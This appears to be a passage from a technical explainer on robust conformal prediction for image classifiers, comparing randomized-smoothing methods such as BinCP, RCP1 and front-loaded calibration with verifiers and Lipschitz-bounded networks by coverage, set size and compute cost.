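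The rules are stricter when the uncorrected estimate serves as the conformal score. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves that coverage still holds with early stopping if the calibration and test examples use the same stopping rule and that rule does not depend on the true label. The proof is for a different kind of sampling, in which a language model answers the same question several times. Using a fixed count at calibration but stopping early at test time breaks exchangeability. For example, the early-stopping rule drops the label with an exact share of 0.70 far more often than would be expected from a calibration with 150 copies.

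Using the same stopping rule for calibration and testing is difficult with prediction sets. The obvious rule is to stop when every label's score is far from the threshold, which isn't known until calibration is finished. The user would need to get a provisional threshold from separate labelled pictures and use it in the stopping rule for both stages.

### How much is left to save?

The 34-fold saving was relative to 100,000 copies, but BinCP uses only about 150 on CIFAR-10, hardly more than the first stage of the staged test. In the example, no label can be dropped before the 17th copy, so stopping early could reduce the 150 copies at most ninefold, and by much less for pictures with a plausible second label.

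Mouzouni found that stopping early saved nothing in the language-model setting. A stopping rule that allowed a 5% chance of failure needed at least 53 answers, while a typical budget is about 10. That rule is more demanding because it has to identify the most frequent answer when the number of possible answers is unlimited.

Graphics cards reduce the benefit further because they process many copies at once. Voráček dealt with this by filling each batch of 100 with copies of different undecided pictures. That works for a large collection, but for a single picture, processing 100 copies may take little longer than processing 20.

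An attacker could also remove the saving by pushing a label's share close to the cutoff, which would force the method to use its full budget. Coverage would still hold, but the user would need enough computing power for the worst case. Cohen and colleagues note that a small perturbation can similarly bring two labels' shares so close together that their prediction procedure often declines to answer.

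Early stopping therefore looks most useful where the fixed sample count is still in the thousands, as in the ImageNet experiments with 2,000 copies. However, ImageNet's thousand labels also make it more likely that one of them is hard to decide. For smaller problems, lowering the fixed count has worked better. The 2025 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues needs only one copy, so early stopping can't reduce the count further.

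## Can one random sample be enough?

One noisy copy of each picture is enough to build certified prediction sets, and on CIFAR-10 these sets are about as small as those BinCP builds from 100 copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a method called RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample). However, RCP1 needs more labelled pictures at large radii, and it can return different sets for the same picture on different runs.

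The methods described so far can't work with a single copy. With N = 1, the Hoeffding margin in RSCP+ is 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the prediction set includes every label. RCP1 has no such margin because it never estimates a smoothed score.

### Ordinary conformal prediction on noisy pictures

RCP1 is ordinary conformal prediction with noise added to the pictures and a stricter coverage level. For a target of 1−α, a radius r and noise of strength σ, it runs as follows:

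1. Calculate a raised level, 1−α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) + r/σ).
2. Add one random pattern of noise to each calibration picture, run it through the classifier once, and record the true label's score.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n+1)(1−α′), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Add one fresh pattern of noise to the new picture, run it through the classifier once, and keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

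For a 90% target with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the user calibrates at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) = Φ(1.282 + 0.5) = 0.963, or 96.3%. With 500 calibration pictures, this moves the threshold from the 451st sorted score to the 483rd. The user doesn't need to adjust for the attacker again at test time.

The paper's pseudocode computes the raised level but then takes the threshold at the original α. This is evidently a mistake, since the text and the published coverage figures both use the raised level.

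### Certifying the coverage instead of a score

Earlier methods prove robustness by showing that if the ordinary set for the clean picture contains the true label, the robust set for the altered picture does too. This can't hold with a single noisy copy, because whether the set contains the label depends partly on the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the set contains the label.

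Once calibration has fixed the threshold, let β be the probability that a given clean test picture's true label scores at or below the threshold after random noise is added to the picture. If the label does so for 97% of noise patterns, β is 0.97.

This β is an average over Gaussian noise of a function that equals 1 where the label passes and 0 where it fails. The smoothing bound applies to every such average, so an attacker who moves the picture by r or less can't push β below

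Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

Estimating β for a particular picture would take many noisy copies, but conformal prediction guarantees a lower bound on its average over pictures and calibration sets. Adding independent noise to every picture keeps the pictures exchangeable, so the true label of a clean picture with noise added passes with probability at least 1−α′. That probability is the average of β.

The last step turns the bound for each picture into a bound on the average. The bound is a convex function of β because its slope, e^(sz − s²/2) with s = r/σ and z = Φ⁻¹(β), increases with β. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. So the average coverage under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α′) − r/σ), which equals 1−α by the choice of α′ in step 1.

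Three invented collections of pictures show how this works with r/σ = 0.5. All have the same average β:

| How β is spread over the pictures | Coverage of clean pictures | Lowest possible coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture has 96.3% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Half have 100%, half have 92.5% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| 96.3% of the pictures have 100%, the rest have 0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

RCP1 can't distinguish these collections with one copy per picture, so it has to treat every collection as the first kind. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) therefore describe Jensen's inequality as the drawback of calibrating with a single sample. Real collections mix easy and hard pictures, which leaves some spare coverage.

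The two-label classifier with a straight boundary is an example of the first row. Uncorrected RSCP's coverage on it fell from 91% to 80%, which is exactly the drop the bound allows for β = 0.91. RCP1 would calibrate at 96.3% instead of 90%. Only 91% of the calibration scores are 0, so the threshold would become 1 and every set would contain both labels, making the sets valid but useless.

The certificate applies to 1−α′, which the user calculates rather than estimates from noisy copies, so no finite-sample correction is needed. As with BinCP, the score doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1.

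Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the proof also works for noise that isn't Gaussian, because the worst-case bound for any noise distribution is the highest of a family of straight lines and is therefore convex. The proof also applies beyond classification to regression, where the prediction set is a range of numbers. They also adapted the method to mark every pixel that might belong to a car in street scenes, where protection at a radius of 0.06 increased the average marked area from 8.3% of the picture to 11.0%.

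### The price of a larger radius

On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 with σ = 0.5, a 90% target and the noise-trained ResNet classifier from the work of Cohen and colleagues. They used 2,048 pictures, drew 10% of them (about 205) at random for calibration, and repeated this 100 times. The raised levels and minimum calibration sizes below follow from the formulas, while the last two columns are measurements on clean pictures:

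| Radius r | Raised level | Fewest calibration pictures | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 12 | 92.1% | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 15 | 93.7% | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 | 96.6% | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 97.8% | 46 | 98.0% | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 | 100% | 10.00 |

The coverage of clean pictures is almost exactly the raised level. The small excess comes from rounding up the threshold's position. For example, with 205 calibration pictures and r = 0.25, the threshold is the 199th score, so the coverage is 199/206, or 96.6%.

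Sets grow with the radius because a larger radius requires a higher level, which raises the threshold to cover harder pictures. At r = 0.5, the threshold is the second-highest of the 205 calibration scores. A threshold high enough to include the true label of such a hard picture also lets in many wrong labels on easier ones.

### Labelled pictures become the limit

At r = 0.75, every set contained all ten labels because there were too few calibration pictures. The threshold has to be one of the n calibration scores, so the position (n+1)(1−α′) can't exceed n. This requires

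n ≥ 1/α′ − 1.

An α′ of 0.27% requires about 370 labelled pictures. With 205, the formula gives the 206th score as the threshold, which doesn't exist, so the only valid set contains every label. A better classifier wouldn't help, because this minimum depends only on α and r/σ.

The other published CIFAR-10 results fit this limit. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.37, the minimum is 347 pictures, and every set was trivial. Every set was also trivial with σ = 0.5, r = 0.5 and a 95% target, where the minimum is 244. Lowering the target to 85% reduces the minimum at r = 0.75 to 178, and the average set in that case had 6.28 labels.

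On ImageNet, all sets became trivial at r = 1, where avoiding this requires at least about 1,940 calibration pictures. The paper describes calibrating on 10% of 50,000 pictures, or 5,000, which should have been enough. The calibration sets were probably smaller than described, because coverage varied between runs by 0.8 percentage points at r = 0.06, which is about what 1,000 calibration pictures would produce. Using 5,000 would give about half that variation.

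More noise relaxes the limit. With σ = 1 instead of 0.5, a radius of 0.75 needs only 47 calibration pictures. But classifiers make many more mistakes at that noise strength, so the sets may still be large.

In practice, a user needs several times the minimum number of calibration pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) measured this for a related one-sample method that approves or rejects a single predicted label. At r = 0.12, the same formula gave a minimum of 33 calibration pictures. With 25, the method approved none of the test pictures. With 50, it approved 39%, but with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across 500 random calibration sets. With 500, it approved 47%, give or take 4 points, and further calibration pictures added little.

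A small calibration set also makes the robust guarantee less dependable for any one user, because the 90% is an average over calibration sets. With r/σ = 1 and 205 calibration pictures, about one calibration set in 30 will give less than 97.5% coverage of clean pictures instead of the expected 99%. At 97.5%, the certified coverage under attack is only 83%. The bound is steep near 1, so a small shortfall on clean pictures becomes a much larger one under attack.

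### How many copies does BinCP need to match it?

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with BinCP, using the same ResNet classifiers for both methods and varying BinCP's sample count. They published the differences in average set size, and adding these to RCP1's averages gives approximate sizes for BinCP on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Radius r | RCP1, 1 copy | BinCP, 50 copies | BinCP, 100 copies | BinCP, 200 copies |
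|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.37 | 4.5 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 |

At this noise strength, BinCP needs more than 200 copies to match RCP1 at radii up to 0.18, but slightly fewer than 100 at a radius of 0.5. RCP1 does best at small radii because it barely has to raise its coverage level there, while BinCP must still allow for sampling error. At large radii, RCP1's threshold depends on the few hardest calibration pictures.

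With weaker noise, σ = 0.25, BinCP needs fewer copies to match RCP1, about 190 at r = 0.06 and about 70 at r = 0.25. If each method uses the better of the two noise strengths at each radius, which makes the comparison fair, the published differences imply a break-even point between about 80 and 190 copies, and near 100 at most radii. On ImageNet, the paper likewise finds that RCP1's sets are similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies.

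The radius at which BinCP collapses also depends on its settings. With 150 copies and σ = 0.25, its sets still averaged about 3.9 labels at r = 0.37. That radius is slightly beyond the limit of 0.34 calculated earlier for p = 0.6 and η = 0.01, so these runs probably used somewhat different settings.

With thousands of copies, BinCP is clearly better. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski had run it with 2,000 copies on the same kind of classifier and with similar numbers of calibration pictures. Using the better noise strength for each method, the averages compare as follows:

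| Radius r | RCP1, 1 copy | BinCP, 2,000 copies | Extra labels with RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.16 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 0.12 | 2.65 | 1.95 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 3.74 | 2.39 | 56% |
| 0.50 | 5.30 | 3.48 | 52% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap at r = 0.25 and above is too large to be explained by differences in setup. Zargarbashi and colleagues say they don't expect RCP1 to perform best when compute is unlimited. They offer it for cases where a hundred passes per picture is too many.

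### Why the average can mislead with a thousand labels

On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues also report the share of small sets, because average set size can be misleading. In their example, one method returns a single label for half of the pictures and all 1,000 labels for the other half, for an average of about 500. A second method that returns 100 labels for every picture has a much smaller average but is less useful, because a list of 100 labels rarely helps anyone.

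RCP1's results with the ResNet classifier and a 90% target show how much the average hides:

| Radius r | Average set size | One label or none | At most 5 labels | At most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 13.9% | 43.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.12 | 18.2 | 12.0% | 38.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8.2% | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 11.5% |

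At r = 0.25, the average set has 34 labels, but 43% of the pictures get ten or fewer. At r = 0.5, a quarter of the pictures get a short list, although the average set has close to 100 labels.

The share of small sets can also be misleading, since a method could return many small sets that are wrong. The researchers checked coverage separately for the small sets and found it above the target in every setup. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, so anyone using a new classifier or dataset has to repeat the check. RCP1 again fell between BinCP with 64 copies and BinCP with 128 on this measure.

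### Different sets for the same picture

Because RCP1 uses only one pattern of noise, a label that passes on 70% of noisy copies is in the set 70% of the time. Someone who submits the same picture twice may get {cat} the first time and {cat, dog} the second. BinCP averages over its copies, so its sets are steadier. When Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with 150 copies for BinCP, the size of RCP1's set for a given picture varied considerably more. This variation doesn't reduce coverage, because the guarantee already accounts for the randomness.

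A user could run RCP1 several times and keep the labels that appear in more than half of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if each set has coverage of at least 1−α, this majority vote has coverage of at least 1−2α. The vote excludes the true label only if at least half of the sets miss it. Since on average at most a fraction α of the sets miss it, the probability of this is at most 2α.

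A vote over 90% sets is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage, though its actual coverage may well be higher. To guarantee 90%, the user needs sets with 95% robust coverage, which at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 raises the calibration level from 96.3% to 98.4%. The vote also requires one forward pass per run. BinCP already counts the copies on which each label passes, so anyone who has enough compute for a hundred runs is probably better off with BinCP.

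Running RCP1 several times and keeping the smallest set is not safe. Suppose the true label is the only plausible one for a picture and passes on 90% of noisy copies. In ten runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one set leaves it out, and that set is the smallest. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) instead chooses among the sets with a partly random rule that limits the loss of coverage. Removing this randomness requires a weighted vote, which at least doubles the permitted failure rate, as the majority vote does.

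### A guarantee averaged over the noise

RCP1's robust guarantee holds on average over the noise. Like the guarantees of the many-sample methods, it requires every query to use fresh noise that the attacker can't see in advance.

The guarantee fails if the noise is fixed. Adding the same known pattern to every picture turns the classifier into another deterministic network, and an attacker can search for a perturbation that defeats it, as with ordinary conformal prediction. A developer could cause this accidentally, for example by resetting the random seed before every query to make the results reproducible. Fixed noise does no harm on clean pictures, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that ordinary coverage holds for any fixed noise patterns as well as on average.

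BinCP and the other many-sample methods give a stronger guarantee for each picture. If BinCP's ordinary set for the clean picture contains the true label, its robust set also contains that label under every perturbation within the radius, apart from a small permitted failure rate. RCP1 guarantees only that 90% of altered pictures are covered on average, and the 10% of misses can be spread over all of them.

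The difference matters if an attacker can submit the same altered picture repeatedly. Suppose an attacker submits each of 1,000 such pictures ten times, with fresh noise each time. With BinCP, about 900 or more should be covered in nearly every attempt. With RCP1, every picture might have a 90% chance of being covered on each attempt, in which case only about 350 would be covered in all ten. For the others, the attacker could keep an answer that left out the true label.

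## Should the samples be spent at calibration or at prediction?

Extra noisy copies usually add less compute at calibration than at prediction, because a user calibrates once and then makes predictions for as long as the system runs. Most methods still use the same number of copies at both stages. BinCP uses a hundred or more copies of every calibration picture and every new picture, and RCP1 uses one copy of each. *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes many copies at calibration and one or a few at prediction.

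### What one extra copy costs

With n calibration pictures and M predictions, the total number of forward passes is

n × (copies per calibration picture) + M × (copies per new picture).

For 1,000 calibration pictures and one million predictions, the totals are:

| Copies at calibration | Copies at prediction | Calibration passes | Prediction passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128,000 | 128,000,000 | 128,128,000 |
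| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 128 | 1 | 128,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,128,000 |

Going from one copy to 128 at calibration adds 127,000 passes, which raises the total by 13%. Doing the same at prediction adds 127 million. Each extra copy adds n passes at calibration, where n is the number of calibration pictures, and M passes at prediction, where M is the number of predictions. Adding copies at calibration therefore takes less compute once the predictions outnumber the calibration pictures.

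Heavier calibration needs more predictions before it saves compute. With 10,000 copies of each calibration picture, calibration takes 10 million passes. If each prediction then uses one copy, the total drops below that of using 128 copies at both stages after about 78,000 predictions. After a million predictions, the totals are 11 million and 128 million passes. Heavy calibration always takes more passes than using one copy at both stages, so it is worthwhile only if it produces smaller sets.

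M counts only the predictions made before the next calibration. A new model, a different noise strength or a change in the kind of pictures requires recalibration. Someone who recalibrates daily with 10,000 copies and makes only 10,000 predictions a day would use about seven times as many passes as with 128 copies at both stages. A new radius or coverage target needs no new passes, because the user can reuse the network's stored outputs for the noisy copies, as Zargarbashi and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments.

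### Measured running times

In the 2025 paper on RCP1, Zargarbashi and colleagues timed a large model on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. A diffusion model first removes the noise from each copy, and a vision transformer then classifies the result. For ImageNet, the two networks have 552 million and 305 million parameters. The times for 1,000 pictures were:

| Copies per picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
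|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 33 seconds |
| 64 | 1 minute 9 seconds | 35.5 minutes |
| 128 | 2 minutes 19 seconds | 71 minutes |
| 256 | 4 minutes 39 seconds | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The researchers scaled these figures from longer runs, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of images and copies. The figures therefore measure throughput, and a single image processed alone may take longer per pass.

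On one card, at 33 milliseconds per ImageNet pass, the million predictions in the example take about 9.3 hours with one copy at both stages and 10.4 hours with 128 copies at calibration and one at prediction. With 128 copies at both stages, they take 49 days.

### A larger model instead of more copies

Someone who has enough compute for 128 passes of a small network per picture could instead run a much larger network once. A more accurate classifier gives smaller sets, and the denoiser lets the user choose a classifier that was not trained on noisy pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that RCP1 gave smaller ImageNet sets with the large model than with a ResNet, the older and much smaller network used in most of the experiments described so far.

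They also write that RCP1 on the large model has considerably less overhead than BinCP on the ResNet. Their running times support this only when BinCP uses many copies. The ResNet processed 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 copies each in 2 hours and 52 minutes, or about 0.2 milliseconds per pass. RCP1's single pass through the large model takes 33 milliseconds, as long as 161 ResNet passes. BinCP on the ResNet is therefore slightly faster with 128 copies, at about 26 milliseconds per picture, but slower with 256 copies, at 53 milliseconds.

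The 2026 paper's one-copy method, ProxC, approves or rejects a single predicted label. At a radius of 0.25 on ImageNet, it approved a correct label for 41.7% of pictures with the ResNet and 47.0% with the larger model. A standard certificate using the ResNet and 2,000 copies reached 53.6%, and its guarantee is stricter because it applies to each picture separately. The larger model helps when the budget is tight, but here it did not make up for using only one copy.

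### Why the two stages can use different counts

Conformal prediction normally needs calibration and test scores to come from the same procedure. Suppose that, for every picture, the true label scores 0 on 80% of noisy copies and 1 on the rest. Averages over 128 copies cluster around 0.20, so calibrating on them for 90% coverage gives a threshold of about 0.25. If a new picture is scored on only one copy, its true label scores 1 a fifth of the time and is left out of the prediction set, so coverage is only 80%.

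As with early stopping, calibration and testing can use different sample counts if calibration bounds an exact quantity, such as the share of all possible noisy copies on which the true label passes. The test stage then relies on that bound.

BinCP already has this structure. For the earlier example with 200 calibration pictures and r/σ = 0.5, equal and unequal counts give:

| Copies at calibration | Copies at prediction | Yes share a label needs |
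|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 13% |
| 150 | 2,000 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 32% |

A higher requirement excludes more wrong labels. Adding 1,850 copies per picture helps almost equally at either stage, but it takes 370,000 passes once at calibration and 1.85 billion passes at prediction for a million pictures.

This cannot bring BinCP down to one copy at prediction, because it must still estimate each label's yes share for the new picture.

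### Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction

The ICML paper uses many samples at calibration and as few as one at prediction. According to the paper, this produces considerably smaller sets at larger radii, and its computational complexity matches the state of the art when predictions far outnumber calibration images. Like the other smoothing methods, this method works with any model.

A proof in the 2026 paper on ProxC shows how front-loading can work. It rests on conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that limits the average of any error that can only shrink as the threshold becomes more cautious. The proof also applies to prediction sets if the error is a set that misses the true label. The procedure below is this application, and the ICML method may differ in its details:

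1. For a candidate threshold, run many noisy copies of each calibration picture and find the share on which the true label fails. Call the exact share m.
2. Raise m to Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ), the highest failure probability that an attacker could cause for that picture.
3. Add up these worst-case values, add 1 for the unseen picture, and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 10%.
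5. For a new picture, run one noisy copy and keep every label that scores at or below the threshold.

The new picture also has a worst-case failure probability, which is exchangeable with those of the calibration pictures. Risk control guarantees that this probability is at most 10% on average, even though nobody computes it. The prediction set from a single copy with fresh noise misses the true label with at most this probability, so one copy is enough for 90% robust coverage.

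### Why the gain grows with the radius

RCP1 averages failures over all pictures before allowing for the attacker, so it has to assume that every picture fails equally often. Heavy calibration allows for the attacker on each picture before averaging, so it benefits when failures are concentrated in a few hard pictures.

The following invented cases show the clean coverage needed to guarantee 90% under attack, with sampling error left out:

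| How failures are spread | r/σ = 0.5 | r/σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all pictures, as RCP1 must assume | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Equally over 20% of the pictures, none elsewhere | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% of the pictures always fail, the rest never do | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In the middle case, the permitted failure rate on clean pictures rises from 3.7% to 6.2% at the smaller ratio and from 1.1% to 3.2% at the larger one. For the larger ratio, the published RCP1 averages on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 suggest that sets would shrink from 5.3 labels when calibrated at 98.9% to about 4.0, by interpolation, when calibrated at 96.8%.

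Heavy calibration also removes RCP1's need for extra labelled pictures at large radii. RCP1 needed at least 369 labelled pictures at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.5. The front-loaded rule compares an average with 10% at every radius, so the minimum is about ten pictures. In practice it needs more, because an average over ten pictures is very unreliable.

### How many copies calibration needs

Treating the measured shares as exact would break the guarantee, as it does in uncorrected RSCP. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) therefore replace each share with the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. They divide a total failure allowance, 0.001 in their experiments, among the calibration pictures and lower the target error rate by the same amount.

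With too few calibration copies, these intervals force every prediction set to include every label. With 1,000 pictures and 128 copies each, the interval for a true label that never fails still has an upper end of about 10%. At r/σ = 0.5 an attacker could raise that to 22%, above the permitted 10%, so only a threshold that admits every label would qualify. By the same calculation, the rule needs at least about 370 copies per picture at r/σ = 0.5, 1,260 at r/σ = 1 and 5,300 at r/σ = 1.5 before any set can leave out a label. The 128 calibration copies in the compute example are therefore too few for this rule, although using 10,000 would still keep the total at 11 million passes.

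The search for a threshold adds a complication. If a user tries many thresholds on the same noisy copies and picks the lowest that qualifies, the choice will favour one for which the noise happened to look good. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this in two phases:

- The first phase uses one batch of noise to choose a single candidate threshold, with a little slack.
- The second phase draws fresh noise, computes the intervals for that candidate alone, and accepts it only if the average is low enough.

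Both phases can use the same calibration pictures, because only reusing the noise causes the bias. If the candidate fails, the user must use the safe threshold, which for prediction sets admits every label. The user may try again with new noise only if they planned for it and divided the failure allowance among the attempts.

### Evidence from approving single labels

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested heavy calibration with ProxC, which approves a label if its score on one noisy copy is high enough. The guarantee is that on average at most 5% of pictures get an approval although an attack has changed the label. The tests used ImageNet, the large model, σ = 0.5 and 400 calibration pictures in the heavy version. The table gives the share of pictures approved:

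| Radius r | One copy to set the threshold | 20,000 copies to set the threshold | Standard certificate, 10,000 copies per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 84.1% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 0.12 | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.18 | 67.1% | 68.5% | 82.2% |
| 0.25 | 58.6% | 63.6% | 79.0% |
| 0.38 | 47.6% | 56.0% | 73.4% |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| 0.75 | none | 38.9% | 59.8% |

The first two columns use one copy per prediction to decide on approval and 50 more to choose the label. Both versions also run the standard certificate on every calibration picture, so calibrating even the lighter one takes substantial compute.

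At the smallest radii, heavy calibration made no clear difference. The gap in approval rates was smaller than the variation between runs, and the safety margins probably cancelled the small potential gain. At a radius of 0.5, heavy calibration raised the approval rate by 12 percentage points. At 0.75, the lighter version approved nothing because its formula required about 1,200 calibration pictures.

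These results agree with the ICML paper's claim that front-loading helps at larger radii, but they can't be converted into set sizes, because an approval concerns one label and the size of a prediction set depends on every plausible label.

The number of calibration copies mattered little at small radii and a lot at large ones:

| Calibration copies per picture | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
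| 1,000 | 62.2% | 39.2% | none |
| 2,500 | 63.9% | 46.1% | none |
| 5,000 | 64.6% | 48.1% | 21.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| 20,000 | 63.6% | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The interval calculation explains why results are missing at 0.75. At that value, about 40% of the pictures fail the standard certificate and can contribute false approvals. Even if the method approved none of their noisy copies, the average error calculated from the intervals would be about 6% with 2,500 copies, which is above the 5% limit, and about 4% with 5,000.

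Running 20,000 copies of each of 400 pictures takes 8 million passes, or about three days on one H100 at the speed measured for the large model. A thousand copies of each would take under four hours and would be enough at a radius of 0.25. The ResNet could do the 8 million passes in less than half an hour.

### A few copies at prediction for steadier sets

Even when many samples are used at calibration, predicting from a single noisy copy can give a different set each time. *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction* uses a few repeated copies at prediction and reports that this makes the sets nearly deterministic and consistent in size without weakening the robust guarantee.

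Risk control suggests one way to keep the full guarantee. A majority vote over separate RCP1 sets can double the permitted failure rate, because the user knows only the average failure probability of the sets. Heavy calibration bounds this probability for each calibration picture, so the user can calculate how often a vote would fail and calibrate for the vote itself. Take a vote over five copies, which keeps a label if it passes on at least three:

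| Worst-case chance that the true label fails on one copy | Chance that it fails the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |

The user would use the second column's values in the average and choose the threshold as before, again aiming for at most 10%. The vote pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the same picture more often gets the same set. The vote could make the sets larger or smaller, depending on how many calibration pictures lie on each side of 50%.

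In the compute example with 10,000 calibration copies, using five copies per prediction instead of one would raise the total from 11 million passes to 15 million.

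## How do sets certified without random sampling compare?

Verifiers, Lipschitz-bounded networks and de-randomized smoothing certify prediction sets without random sampling, so they need no finite-sample correction. On CIFAR-10, however, the published verifier and Lipschitz sets protect only against perturbations of length 0.03, and BinCP returns smaller sets at twice that radius. De-randomized smoothing uses a different distance measure, and the networks in these experiments also differ, so set sizes alone can't show which method is best.

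### Verifiers

A neural network verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and computes limits on its outputs for every picture within distance r. The simplest kind carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose an input number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both copy it, and a third neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The third neuron's value is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such limits always contain the true value but are too wide, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. More elaborate verifiers give narrower limits but take longer.

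In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary and colleagues use these limits in place of a smoothing bound. Like CAS, their method has a test-time version and a calibration-time version, and the calibration-time version needs only one ordinary pass per new picture. With a 90% target, the average set sizes on attacked pictures were:

| Image collection | Radius r | Ordinary sets | Verifier at test time | Verifier at calibration | RSCP+ with PTT, 1,024 copies |
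|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.72 | 4.45 | 5.02 | 8.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 6.70 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 0.02 | 38.2 | 72.5 | 77.8 | 90.6 |

These radii are very small. A perturbation of length 0.03 can change 58 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by one step out of 255. The attack lowered the coverage of ordinary CIFAR-10 sets only to 87.8%, while the test-time verifier's sets covered 98.6%, far more than necessary.

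Verification also took longer, at about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 picture, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Verifying all 4,500 calibration pictures would take about 38 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 9 hours for CIFAR-100. The calibration-time version does this once and repeats it only if the radius changes.

The comparison with smoothing is less favourable to verifiers than the averages suggest. Jeary and colleagues didn't train their networks on noisy images, and RSCP+ often gave trivial sets, which contain every label. Its published average set size and confidence interval on CIFAR-10 imply that this happened in about three quarters of the 50 random splits. In the other splits, its sets averaged about 3.5 labels, fewer than the verifier's 4.45.

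### Are BinCP's sets really less than half the size?

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski write that the verifier needs about 4.45 labels on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.02 and that BinCP's sets are less than half that size at the same radius. In the original paper, however, 4.45 labels is the result for r = 0.03.

Their claim still holds after the correction. With σ = 0.12 and 2,000 copies, BinCP's sets averaged 1.48 labels at r = 0.06, which is a third of the verifier's set size and twice its radius. With σ = 0.5, they averaged 4.29 labels at r = 0.75, which is 25 times the verifier's radius.

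But BinCP used a network much better suited to the purpose, a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images. The verifier's network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, 76.5% accuracy, and no robust training. Even its ordinary sets, which make no allowance for an attacker, contained more labels on average than BinCP's certified sets.

Comparing how much the sets grew is slightly fairer. The verifier added 2.7 labels to the ordinary sets to protect against perturbations of length 0.03, while BinCP's sets grew by only 0.19 labels when the radius rose from 0.06 to 0.12. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of training. Jeary and colleagues say that adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures, would tighten a verifier's limits. They left it out because they assumed that the size of the attack is unknown during training. Running the verifier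 on BinCP's network probably wouldn't separate the two effects either, because the verifier's limits become too loose to be useful in large networks.

Verifiers can also handle other measures of distance, such as the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, the test-time verifier's sets averaged 2.26 labels on CIFAR-10. But changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.001 moves it a Euclidean distance of only 0.055, so BinCP's sets at r = 0.06, which average 1.48 labels, cover these attacks too. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

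### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) get M, the limit on how far an attacker can raise any label's score, from the network's design. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L times r. They restrict the weights during training so that the constant is 1, which means an attacker who moves the picture by r can change each label's raw output (the number before softmax) by at most r.

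Massena and colleagues turn the raw output into a score with an S-shaped curve. With the tighter of their two bounds, the method amounts to this:

1. Run each calibration picture through the network once and find the raw output c that about 90% of the true labels reach.
2. Run the new picture through once and keep every label whose raw output is at least c − r.

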